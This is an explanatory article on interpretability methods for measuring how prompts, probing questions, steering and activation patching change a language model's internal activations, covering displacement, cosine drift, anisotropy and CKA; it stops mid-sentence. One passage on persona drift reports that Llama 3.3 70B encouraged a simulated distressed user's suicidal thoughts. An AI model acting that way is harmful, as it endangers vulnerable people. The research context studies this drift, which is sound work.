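# Measuring how much a question, prompt or intervention changes a language model's internal representations

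## What can change inside a model, and what cannot

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, transforms them in steps, and finishes with a probability for each possible next piece of text. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or states. Researchers study them for information that the output may not contain, such as whether the model represents a statement as true or what emotional tone its replies carry. Some methods leave the activations unchanged, while others add text to the model's input or overwrite the numbers directly. When a method does either of these, researchers have to determine how much the state of interest has changed.

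Common measures of change in a model's representations include the distance between activations, scores for how well the relations among a set of inputs are preserved, the divergence between output probabilities, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on activations. Each compares a baseline run of the model with a run that includes the added question, prompt or edit. The model's architecture determines which activations can differ between the two runs, so many can be ruled out before measuring.

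### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full how they work. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) studied the internal effects of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each vector. A 500-token prompt therefore produces 13,000 activations in this model, one for each token position at each layer, or about 30 million numbers.

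Each layer does two things to the vector at a given position. Attention forms a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward network then takes the vector at that position alone, computes something from it, and adds that too. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, the state x at position i after layer l is

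x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call the running vector at each token position a residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that the components of different layers share. Because every layer adds its output to the stream, a change made at an early layer stays in the sum at every later layer unless a later component cancels it.

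After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits affect them, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. If there are only two candidate tokens, the first token's logit minus the second's equals the first token's log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, log-odds of 1 mean about 73 percent, and log-odds of −1 mean about 27 percent.

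### Why later text leaves earlier states alone

Attention in a decoder-only model is causal, meaning the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a mask enforces this by setting the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight after softmax exactly zero.

Suppose a conversation fills positions 1 to 200 and somebody appends a question at positions 201 to 220. The question doesn't change the embeddings at positions 1 to 200, because the tokens there are the same. In the first layer, attention at those positions uses only positions up to 200, which are all unchanged, and the feed-forward network processes each position separately. The first layer's outputs at positions 1 to 200 are therefore unchanged too. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same reasoning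 applies to every later layer. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) gives this argument as a proof by induction over layers.

Companies that serve models rely on this property. Their software stores the vectors that attention has already computed for earlier tokens, called the KV cache, and reuses them as the text grows. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B by saving a document's cache, reloading it, and continuing from there. All 24 tokens of the continuation matched those from a fresh computation, and the largest difference in any next-token logit was 0.02. Pustovit compared stored facts with the same facts placed in the prompt on 700 questions, across two models of about 8 billion parameters, and the outputs never diverged.

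That 0.02 comes from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and on a graphics processor that order depends partly on the size and shape of the job. The same text can therefore yield slightly different numbers when the server processes it alongside other requests, splits it into different chunks, or reuses a cache. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Vosti*. Running Llama 3.1 8B in the default mode of the inference engine vLLM, they got bit-for-bit identical logits in 177 of 296 comparisons when only the batching varied, and in 3 of 14 when the engine reused a stored prefix. vLLM's batch-invariant mode removed every mismatch for Llama, but some of each type remained for Gemma 3 4B. An engine they built and formally verified to prevent such mismatches gave identical logits throughout.

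Pustovit calls the stored entries bit-identical, which is true mathematically but, on these figures, often false in practice. The two sets of results are compatible, since a discrepancy in the last digits seldom changes which token ranks first. Still, a researcher who wants to interpret small displacements should run the baseline more than once, under the same batching and caching conditions as the changed run, to measure the numerical noise. This measurement also helps test the software, because if appending a question seems to move the states before it by more than the noise, the runs are misaligned.

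The guarantee also fails for models with bidirectional attention, in which every position draws on the whole text. It can fail in some mixture-of-experts models, where a router in each layer decides which of many feed-forward networks, called experts, process each token. Causality holds when the router chooses each token's experts based on that token's own state. In the expert-choice design, the router instead chooses each expert's tokens from the whole batch, so a later token can displace an earlier one, as *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains. This makes the design poorly suited to text generation.

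### Probes, questions and edits

"Probing" refers to procedures with very different effects on the model. In the older usage, a probe is a classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review by Yonatan Belinkov, defines it as a function from the model's representation of an input at some layer to a property of that input, such as a grammatical category. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and they kept the probes' training from affecting the network. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the products, and predicts the property from the sum. A probe of this kind works on a copy of the activation, so it changes nothing inside the model.

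*Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a model without a separate classifier. It turns the standard probing tasks into question–answer pairs for the model itself and adds a prefix that directs the model to the task. The aim is the same as Belinkov's, to find out what the representations contain. But the prefix and question are now part of the input, so they help produce the states that the answer comes from. How much this matters depends on where the question is placed in the input and whether it remains in the context.

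A question can go to a copy of the conversation that the researcher then throws away. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this in conversations of ten turns with eight models. After each of the model's replies they asked it to rate, say, how happy it was from 0 to 9, recorded the rating, and continued the original conversation as if nobody had asked. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) builds the same separation into a monitoring system, in which a second role in the model answers queries about the assistant's behaviour and the assistant's context never includes those queries. In both designs the original run is untouched. (Training the second role is another matter, because it shares the assistant's weights. The researchers had to add a further training objective to hold the assistant's behaviour in place.)

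Representations in the copy can differ from those in the real conversation. Martorell and Bianchi trained linear probes for four affective states and read them at the token that opens the model's answer to the rating question, then at the token that opens its next reply in the real conversation. Only the user message just before the token differed between the two readings. The median gap between the probe scores was 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply, without mentioning feelings, produced a gap of the same size.

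Martorell and Bianchi describe this as the question displacing the probed state, but no activation in the earlier conversation changed, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The 3.1 standard deviations are the distance between the openings of two alternative replies. The rating comes from the first of these, a new state computed after the question. Whether that state carries much information about the earlier ones has to be tested. Attention could in principle bring that information forward, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

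If the question stays in the context, every later position can draw on it. The states before it don't change, but any state after it may differ from what it would have been without the question. The model's own answer stays in the context too. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answers shape its later ones and traces these order effects to internals that vary between models, post-training releases and system prompts. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports experiments that edit an earlier turn and track the effects. Edits that improved the model's later work moved the downstream residual stream further than edits that didn't affect that work, though no single internal signature held across tasks.

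Text placed at the start of the input can change the states at every original token, because they all come after it. *Mirage* (2026), a study of cache security, notes the practical consequence that two requests can share stored values only up to the first token where their texts differ. Even meaningless text changes later states, because the attention weights at each position sum to one and inserted tokens take some of that weight from the rest. When Aleksandrov and colleagues put a block of padding in front of their inputs, matched in length to an optimised prompt, the later states changed substantially and the model did worse at its task. Meaningful text can have a more dramatic effect, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They read the state at the answer token of the same yes/no questions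 with nothing before them and again after a conversation. For questions on the conversation's topic, the direction that had separated factual from non-factual answers separated them the wrong way round after the conversation, but it still worked fairly well for general science questions.

An intervention changes the model's internal states directly, without changing the text. The simplest kind, called steering, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Martorell and Bianchi steered along their probe directions at five neighbouring layers, and the average rating changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive settings. This is evidence that the model uses those directions when it produces a rating.

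Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. These two have the same language and sentence form, so patching between them cannot show where the model represents either. A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position and layer, or something much smaller, such as the output of one attention head.

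An intervention, like a change to the text, cannot affect earlier positions, and it also cannot affect earlier layers. An edit at layer 10 and position 150, for example, leaves layers 1 to 9 unchanged at every position and positions 1 to 149 unchanged at every layer. At layer 10, only position 150 differs, and a researcher who measures there recovers only the size of the edit. From layer 11 on, attention can spread the difference to every position after 150, so the model's response to the edit can be measured only at these later layers.

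### Matching activations between runs

Aleksandrov and colleagues define the displacement for input x, layer l and token position t as the state in the changed run minus the state in the baseline run. All three must be the same in both runs. The state at the word "bank" differs greatly from the state at a full stop in any run, and layers differ in scale and in what they encode, so subtracting across positions or layers would measure those differences instead.

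Holding the position fixed is hard when the runs contain different amounts of text. A prompt of 50 tokens in front of an input pushes the input's first token from position 1 to position 51, so the comparison has to match tokens rather than position numbers. A common solution is to pick a position by its role, such as the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its first word of reply. The tokens of an inserted question have no counterpart in the baseline run, so they have no displacement. Once the model has written different words in the two runs, later positions no longer hold matching tokens, so researchers usually feed the same fixed text through both. Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations that the model under study had never produced, and supplied both "yes" and "no" as answers to each question so that they could read the state at either.

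Formatting is a less obvious source of mismatch. Chat models expect special marker tokens around each message, and Pustovit found that leaving them out lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 6 percentage points. On one model, formatting the system and user messages separately inserted a duplicate start marker without warning, which lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. Errors of that size could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt under study. Pustovit advises checking that the two token sequences are identical wherever they should be before drawing conclusions from a comparison.

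Even with a perfect match, a result holds only for the layer and position at which it was measured. In the padding experiment, Aleksandrov and colleagues measured how much of the movement was common to all inputs by calculating the average displacement's share of the total squared displacement. At layer 6 the share was about 95 percent, so the padding had moved nearly every input in the same direction. At layer 18 it was 48 percent. A property may also be unreadable at the chosen depth. Lampinen and colleagues could decode factuality reliably only from about a third of the way up the model. Position matters as much as layer. In *Don't Ask*, the rating question has no effect on the reply before it but a large effect on the first token after it. A report that a prompt "changed the model's state by 20 percent" is therefore of little use without the layer and position.

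### A small example

A small example with four inputs, each with a state of two numbers, can show how the measures behave. The states come from the last layer, at the position where the model chooses between two possible output tokens, and the log-odds of the first token equal the second coordinate. The example omits the rescaling that real models apply to the vector just before the unembedding matrix. A probe should read the sign of the second coordinate in the baseline run, and this label stays fixed for each input even when the state changes.

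| Input | Label | Baseline state | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | (5, 1) | (5, 4) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | negative | (5, −1) | (5, 2) | (5, −1) |
| 3 | positive | (3, 1) | (3, 4) | (3, −1) |
| 4 | negative | (3, −1) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |

Change A adds the same vector, (0, 3), to every state, as steering with a constant vector does. It is also the extreme case of what the padding did at layer 6, because all of the movement is common to all inputs. The log-odds rise from 1 or −1 to 4 or 2, so the first token is now the more likely one for all four inputs.

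Change B swaps the states of inputs 3 and 4, which amounts to two patches, and leaves the other two inputs alone. The collection of four states is the same as before, and so is the collection of four output distributions, but inputs 3 and 4 now have each other's. Which of the two changes is larger depends on the measure.

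## How far and in what direction an activation moves

The simplest measure of change between two runs is the length of the displacement, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In the small example, change A moves every state by 3, while change B moves inputs 3 and 4 by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. A movement of 3 is large for a state of length 3 and negligible for one of length 400, so researchers usually divide the displacement's length by the baseline activation's length to get the relative displacement. The other common measure, the cosine, depends only on the angle between the two activations.

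### Relative displacement and cosine drift

Let h be the baseline activation and h′ the matching activation in the changed run. Their cosine is

c = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|),

where the dot product h · h′ adds up the products of matching coordinates and the bars denote length. The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine drift is 1 − c.

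For input 3 under change A, h is (3, 1) and h′ is (3, 4). The dot product is 13 and the lengths are 3.16 and 5, so the cosine is 0.82. The relative displacement is 3 / 3.16, or 0.95. The same calculations for every input give the following values.

| Input | Relative displacement, A | Cosine, A | Relative displacement, B | Cosine, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
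| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

On both measures, A is the larger change on average. An exact identity connects them, which Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, uses to separate changes of length from changes of direction. Let r be the ratio of lengths, |h′| / |h|. The squared length of h′ − h is |h′|² + |h|² − 2(h · h′). Dividing by |h|² gives r² + 1 − 2rc, and adding and subtracting 2r turns this into

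squared relative displacement = (r − 1)² + 2r(1 − c).

The term (r − 1)² is zero if the length stays the same, and 2r(1 − c) is zero if the direction stays the same. For input 3 under change A, r is 1.58, so the length term is 0.34 and the direction term is 0.56. Their sum is 0.90, and its square root is the 0.95 in the table. Under change B, the activation for the same input keeps its length, so all of its movement is a change of direction.

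In practice, a change in direction often accounts for most of an activation's movement. Wu continued training a language model on a series of new tasks, using three training methods, and measured how its activations moved on general maths and code inputs. The direction term accounted for more than 96 percent of the squared relative displacement under each method.

Cosine drift makes such movements look small because it grows roughly with the square of the angle. For a small angle θ in radians, 1 − c is about θ²/2. A cosine of 0.99 gives a drift of only 0.01, but the angle is about 8 degrees. If the length hasn't changed, the identity gives a relative displacement of √(2 × 0.01), or about 14 percent of the state's length. At a cosine of 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the displacement about 45 percent.

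### A component that all activations share

Whether 14 percent is a lot depends on how far apart the model's activations normally are. In many language models, activations lie at small angles to one another, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, calculated the average cosine between random pairs of activations. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across six representative models and was highest in Qwen3-8B. In that model, a cosine of 0.99 between the baseline and changed runs is no higher than the average for a random pair.

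A large shared component produces this pattern. Suppose every activation is the sum of a vector common to all inputs and an individual part, and the individual parts are perpendicular to the common vector and to each other. If the common vector is three times as long as each individual part, the cosine between any two activations is 9/10. If it is ten times as long, the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. In that case, replacing an activation's whole individual part with that of an unrelated input would still leave a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new activations. The small example has a milder form of this problem, since Change B swaps the states of inputs 3 and 4 but their cosines are still 0.80.

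The mean-norm ratio in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) is a quick check for a dominant shared component. It is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations. Values near 1 indicate one dominant direction, and the baseline states of the example have a ratio of 0.97.

Rescaling the raw cosine makes it easier to compare models with different levels of anisotropy. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimates the average cosine μ between unrelated questions for each model and uses 1 − μ as the denominator of a normalised score. The average exceeded 0.90 for several Qwen models. In the usual form of this correction, (c − μ) / (1 − μ), where c is the raw cosine, unrelated inputs score 0 on average and identical ones score 1. But rescaling can't change which of two prompts appears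 to have the larger effect at a given layer, because it stretches all the cosines by the same factor.

Subtracting the average activation before taking the cosine helps more, because it removes the shared component. But two runs have two averages, and the result depends on which average the researcher subtracts from each run. In the example, the average state is (4, 0) in the baseline run and (4, 3) after change A. If the researcher subtracts each run's own average, the centred states under A match their baseline counterparts exactly, and the mean cosine is 1. Change B leaves the average unchanged and has a mean centred cosine of 0.50. This reverses the ranking, so B now appears to be the larger change. A gets a score of 1, which indicates no change, even though it made the first token the more likely one for every input.

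Subtracting the baseline average from both runs keeps the shift that all the states share, and the mean cosines become 0.27 for A and 0.50 for B. Because subtracting each run's own average removes that shift, it is a poor way to detect whether a prompt has moved all the states together. It suits questions about how inputs differ from one another, such as whether the model still distinguishes true statements from false ones.

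### A few very large coordinates

The shared component often lies along very few coordinates. Because the dot product is a sum, each coordinate contributes separately to the cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions in four models with 768 coordinates per activation. Three coordinates accounted for 97 percent of the average cosine between random tokens in the last layer of GPT-2, and one coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent in the eleventh layer of XLNet.

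These "rogue dimensions" also determined which tokens looked similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from BERT's eleventh layer, the cosines over the remaining 767 explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the original cosines. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had very little influence on the predictions. The cosine between full activations in those layers therefore depends mostly on a few coordinates that hardly affect the output.

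Even larger values occur at a handful of token positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such values in two coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Setting four such values to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69 percent to 37 percent, while setting them to their averages left it within 0.01 percentage points of the original. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being present, but hardly at all on how they vary between inputs.

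Distances at such a position can be very misleading. If the two largest values occur at the same token, their combined length is about 2,970. Each has a standard deviation of 5.5 percent of its average, so if they also rise and fall together, an ordinary fluctuation moves the state by 5.5 percent, even though removing such fluctuations had almost no effect on performance. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.5, their combined length is 32, and replacing all of them with unrelated values would move the state by only 1.5 percent and leave the cosine at 0.9999.

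Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early steps of the network write these massive values into the residual stream and a few late steps cancel them, so comparisons at middle layers are the most likely to be affected. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found a single coordinate that acts as a trigger in each of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B, that coordinate was 8.8 at the first token of one test sequence and about 1 or less at the other tokens. They also fed random vectors to the feed-forward network that produces the massive values. It produced them when the vector's largest number was in the trigger coordinate, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates. A modest change in one coordinate could therefore cause a displacement in the hundreds.

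Adding text at the start of an input can greatly change the length of an activation, regardless of what the text says. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token carries massive activations. When a prompt is added before the input, the prompt's first token carries them instead, and the activation at the original first token becomes far shorter. Researchers should exclude such positions or report them separately.

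Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections for dominant coordinates that are present at every token, judging each by how well the corrected cosines agreed with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the average helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary widely as well as having large averages. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, was the most consistent method. However, it removes the coordinates' original scale, so a coordinate containing only faint noise counts as much as one the model relies on.

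Another method removes the top principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. Results depended heavily on the number removed, and any useful information in those components is lost. Sometimes this loss is small. Holmström and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B, information about which language a sentence was in lay largely outside the top two components. Replacing each number in an activation with its rank also improved agreement with the human ratings, though often by less, and it discards how far apart the numbers were. These tests compared the corrections against human judgements of word meaning, so they don't establish which correction best identifies movements that affect the model's behaviour.

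### Depth and normalisation

Activation length also depends on the layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each layer added an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream, the sum after L layers would be about √L long. Real streams can grow faster. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the length of the mean activation over token types rises from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma 2. A displacement of length 10 is 29 percent of the mean activation's length at the start of GPT-2 and less than 3 percent at the end, so raw displacements from different layers aren't comparable.

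Relative displacement corrects for this growth, but it can fall with depth simply because the residual stream grows. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10 and no later layer responds to it, the vector keeps its original length while the stream's norm increases. If the norm grows as √L, where L is the layer number, the vector's relative size at layer 40 is half what it was at layer 10. A fall in relative displacement therefore doesn't by itself show that later layers have counteracted or removed the edit.

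Some architectures avoid this growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales its stream according to the number of outputs added so far, which keeps the stream's length roughly constant. In such a model, the raw length of an edit also shrinks with depth.

Most current models also normalise each activation before passing it to attention or the feed-forward network. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length, multiplies it by a constant, and then applies a learned weight to each coordinate. Doubling an activation therefore leaves the input to the next step unchanged, even though the relative displacement is 100 percent. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the next step depends far more on an activation's direction than on its length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that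 normalisation also discards differences in length between tokens.

Length still matters, because the model adds the output of each step to the original, unnormalised stream. The states (3, 1) and (6, 2) give the next step the same input, so the step adds the same output to each, say (0, 1). The results are (3, 2) and (6, 3), so the shorter state has turned by 15 degrees and the longer one by 8. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, similarly argue that as the stream grows with depth, it becomes harder for later layers to change its direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that each layer's output became much smaller relative to the stream around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. A change of length has no immediate effect on the next step's input but can alter how far later layers turn the state, which is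 a good reason to report r and c separately.

### Averaging over inputs and tokens

Studies usually summarise many inputs in one number, and the order of operations affects the result. The average of the four relative displacements under change A is 0.77. Wu instead pools the inputs, adding up the squared displacements, dividing by the sum of the squared baseline lengths, and taking the square root. For change A this gives √(36/72), or 0.71, because pooling gives longer states more weight. The difference can be much larger in a real model, where a token with massive activations and a length of 2,970 has the same weight as about 8,600 tokens of length 32.

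The drift of the average state is a different quantity from the average drift. Under change B the average state is (4, 0) in both runs, so it hasn't moved at all, although two of the four inputs have moved by 63 percent of their length. The two quantities fit together as follows:

average squared displacement = squared length of the average displacement + average squared deviation from it.

For change A this is 9 = 9 + 0, and for change B it is 2 = 0 + 2. Dividing the first term on the right by the total gives the share of common movement from the padding experiment.

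A large shift shared across inputs may account for little of an intervention's effect. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested this with prefix tuning, which improves a model's performance on a task by supplying learned vectors to the attention step in every layer. They calculated the average displacement it caused and added that to the unadapted model's state at every token the model generated. This recovered only about 9 percent of the improvement. The rest evidently depended on something a single fixed vector couldn't supply, such as differences between inputs or changes at other layers.

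Averaging activations over tokens before taking the cosine can make longer texts look more alike, whatever they are about. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) models each token's activation as a shared vector plus independent noise. Averaging over n tokens leaves the shared vector unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the cosine between two averages rises with n. If the shared vector and the noise have equal magnitude, the expected cosine is 0.5 for two unrelated tokens and 0.99 for the averages of two unrelated 100-token texts.

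Mitra and Kumar compared how four code models represented the same programming problems solved in four languages. Differences in token count alone explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in how close the other languages appeared to be to Python. A prompt that lengthens the text would produce the same artefact if a researcher averaged over all the tokens in each run. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the drift at each matched token and then averaging.

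### Movement along one named direction

A researcher can choose a direction with a known meaning and measure how far the activation has moved along it. This helps show what has changed about the model's state, which relative displacement and the cosine do not. If v is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the movement is the dot product of the displacement with v. This projection is negative if the activation moved the opposite way along that direction.

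In the example, the direction (0, 1) represents a preference for the first output token. Change A moves all four states by +3 along it. Change B moves input 3 by −2 and input 4 by +2, so the average movement is 0 and the average size of the movement is 1. Real models also have such directions. Wu shows that when the final state goes straight into the unembedding matrix, movement along the difference between two tokens' weights determines exactly how much the gap between their logits changes.

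For more abstract properties, researchers have to build the direction from examples. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how far a chat model had departed from its default helpful persona. They instructed three models to play 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle, and collected 1,200 answers per character to a common set of questions. They averaged the activations over the tokens of answers that fully adopted a character, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the default persona. The resulting direction points from role-playing towards the default persona.

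Lu and colleagues then tested the axis by pushing activations away from the assistant end. This made the models more willing to adopt other identities, which is evidence that the direction affects behaviour as well as correlating with it. They scaled each push to the average activation length at that layer, since the same vector would have a different relative size elsewhere. In one conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the projection moved steadily away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. In coding conversations, the projection stayed near the assistant end. Total displacement could not have distinguished these cases, because the topic, wording and grammar of a conversation also move the activations. The main directions along which the characters differed together accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation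 in ordinary chat responses.

Movement along a named direction can be informative even when it is a small part of the total displacement. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so if a displacement pointed in a random direction, any one chosen direction would account for 1/2,304 of its squared length on average, or 0.04 percent. A direction that accounted for 2 percent would have 46 times that share. But real displacements tend to follow the shared component and the dominant coordinates, so a direction that overlaps with either can account for a large share for that reason alone. A stricter comparison is with the same displacement's projections onto other directions built in the same way from unrelated examples.

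## Whether the relations among inputs are preserved: CKA and related scores

Displacement and cosine drift describe one input at a time, so they don't show whether a prompt has changed how inputs relate to one another, such as whether the model still represents two similar questions alike and two different ones apart. Change B in the small example alters these relations by swapping the states of inputs 3 and 4. The usual score for such changes is centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing separately trained networks.

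### How linear CKA works

The researcher collects the baseline activations in a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each coordinate, then does the same for the changed run, keeping the inputs in the same order. Subtracting each column's mean gives the centred matrices X and Y. Within each run, the dot product of every pair of rows gives a table of similarities between inputs, K = XXᵀ for the baseline run and L = YYᵀ for the changed run. Linear CKA is the normalised overlap of the two tables,

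CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| |L|),

where ⟨K, L⟩ adds up the products of matching entries and |K| is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is a cosine again, but between two tables of similarities instead of two activations, and it lies between 0 and 1. Some versions replace the dot product with a Gaussian function of distance. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear version.

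In the example, the average baseline state is (4, 0), so the centred states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. Their dot products are as follows.

| Pair of inputs | Baseline | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

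Each full table has 16 entries, since every pair of different inputs appears twice. Under change A the two tables are identical, so CKA is 1. Under change B, only the four diagonal entries are nonzero in both tables, so ⟨K, L⟩ is 4 × 2 × 2, or 16. The squared entries of each table add up to 32, so CKA is 16/32, or 0.5. By this score, B is the larger change and A is no change, the reverse of the ranking by relative displacement.

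### Changes that leave the score at 1

The result for change A holds for any constant shift. Adding the same vector v to every state also raises the column means by v, so Y equals X, L equals K, and CKA is 1, however long v is. A steering vector therefore leaves CKA at 1 at the layer where the researcher adds it, even if it reverses the model's answer to half the inputs. CKA can fall at later layers, because attention and the feed-forward networks may respond to the shift differently for different inputs.

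Rotating or reflecting all the centred states by a matrix Q does not change CKA either. It gives Y = XQ, and since QQᵀ is the identity matrix, YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying the centred states by a constant a multiplies L by a², which cancels in the formula. A CKA of 1 means the two tables are proportional, so the changed states are a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the baseline states.

Ignoring the shift can matter a lot in practice. In the padding experiment by Aleksandrov and colleagues, CKA would miss nearly all of the movement at layer 6.

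### Small movements and small components

CKA falls very slowly at first. Let E be the matrix of centred displacements, so that Y = X + E. The similarity table changes by

D = XEᵀ + EXᵀ + EEᵀ,

which for small movements is proportional to the size of E. CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and K + D. That angle is also roughly proportional to E, but a cosine falls with the square of a small angle. Halving the movement therefore cuts the drop in CKA to about a quarter. *POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to evaluate a method for removing information from trained models, proves that the drop is at most proportional to the size of a mild distortion. The bound is correct but loose, because the drop is really of second order.

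Suppose inputs 3 and 4 move gradually towards each other's positions. CKA is 0.990 after a tenth of the distance, 0.959 after a fifth and 0.5 once they have swapped. One way to make small movements easier to see is to report the angle itself, the arccosine of CKA, which is about 8, 16 and 60 degrees respectively. Unlike CKA, the angle grows in proportion to small movements and obeys the triangle inequality.

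Large components of the activations also count for much more than small ones. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) writes CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each run, with each pair's overlap weighted in proportion to the product of the two variances. Suppose one component holds half of the variance and 50 others hold 1 percent each. The squared shares are 0.25 for the large component and 0.005 for the small ones combined. If a prompt replaced the small components with values of the same variance that were uncorrelated with the originals, it would destroy half of the variation among inputs, but CKA would still be 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98.

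Some language models are close to this case. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activation values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values, one or two components accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance at the affected depths. In Llama-3-8B, whose largest values are only 30 to 40, accounting for the variance took hundreds of components.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much information a representation can lose before CKA changes detectably. They deleted principal components, smallest first, from the last layer of BERT, a small language model with 768 coordinates per activation. They counted a change as detectable once the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting weights. CKA reached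 that threshold only after they had deleted 97 percent of the components, when the accuracy of a linear probe for sentence sentiment had already fallen from 80 percent to 63 percent (guessing gives 50). The threshold suits comparisons between networks but is far too lenient for two runs of one model, which differ at baseline only by numerical noise. Still, the experiment shows that a CKA near 1 is weak evidence that a particular property has survived.

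### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA can also be high for unrelated states. Each diagonal entry in the two tables is an input's dot product with itself, or its squared length, which is positive in both runs whatever the states mean. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the entries off the diagonal are small by comparison. Both tables are then close to multiples of the same diagonal matrix, and their overlap is high.

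Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for independent random matrices. If both have n rows and p columns, it simplifies to

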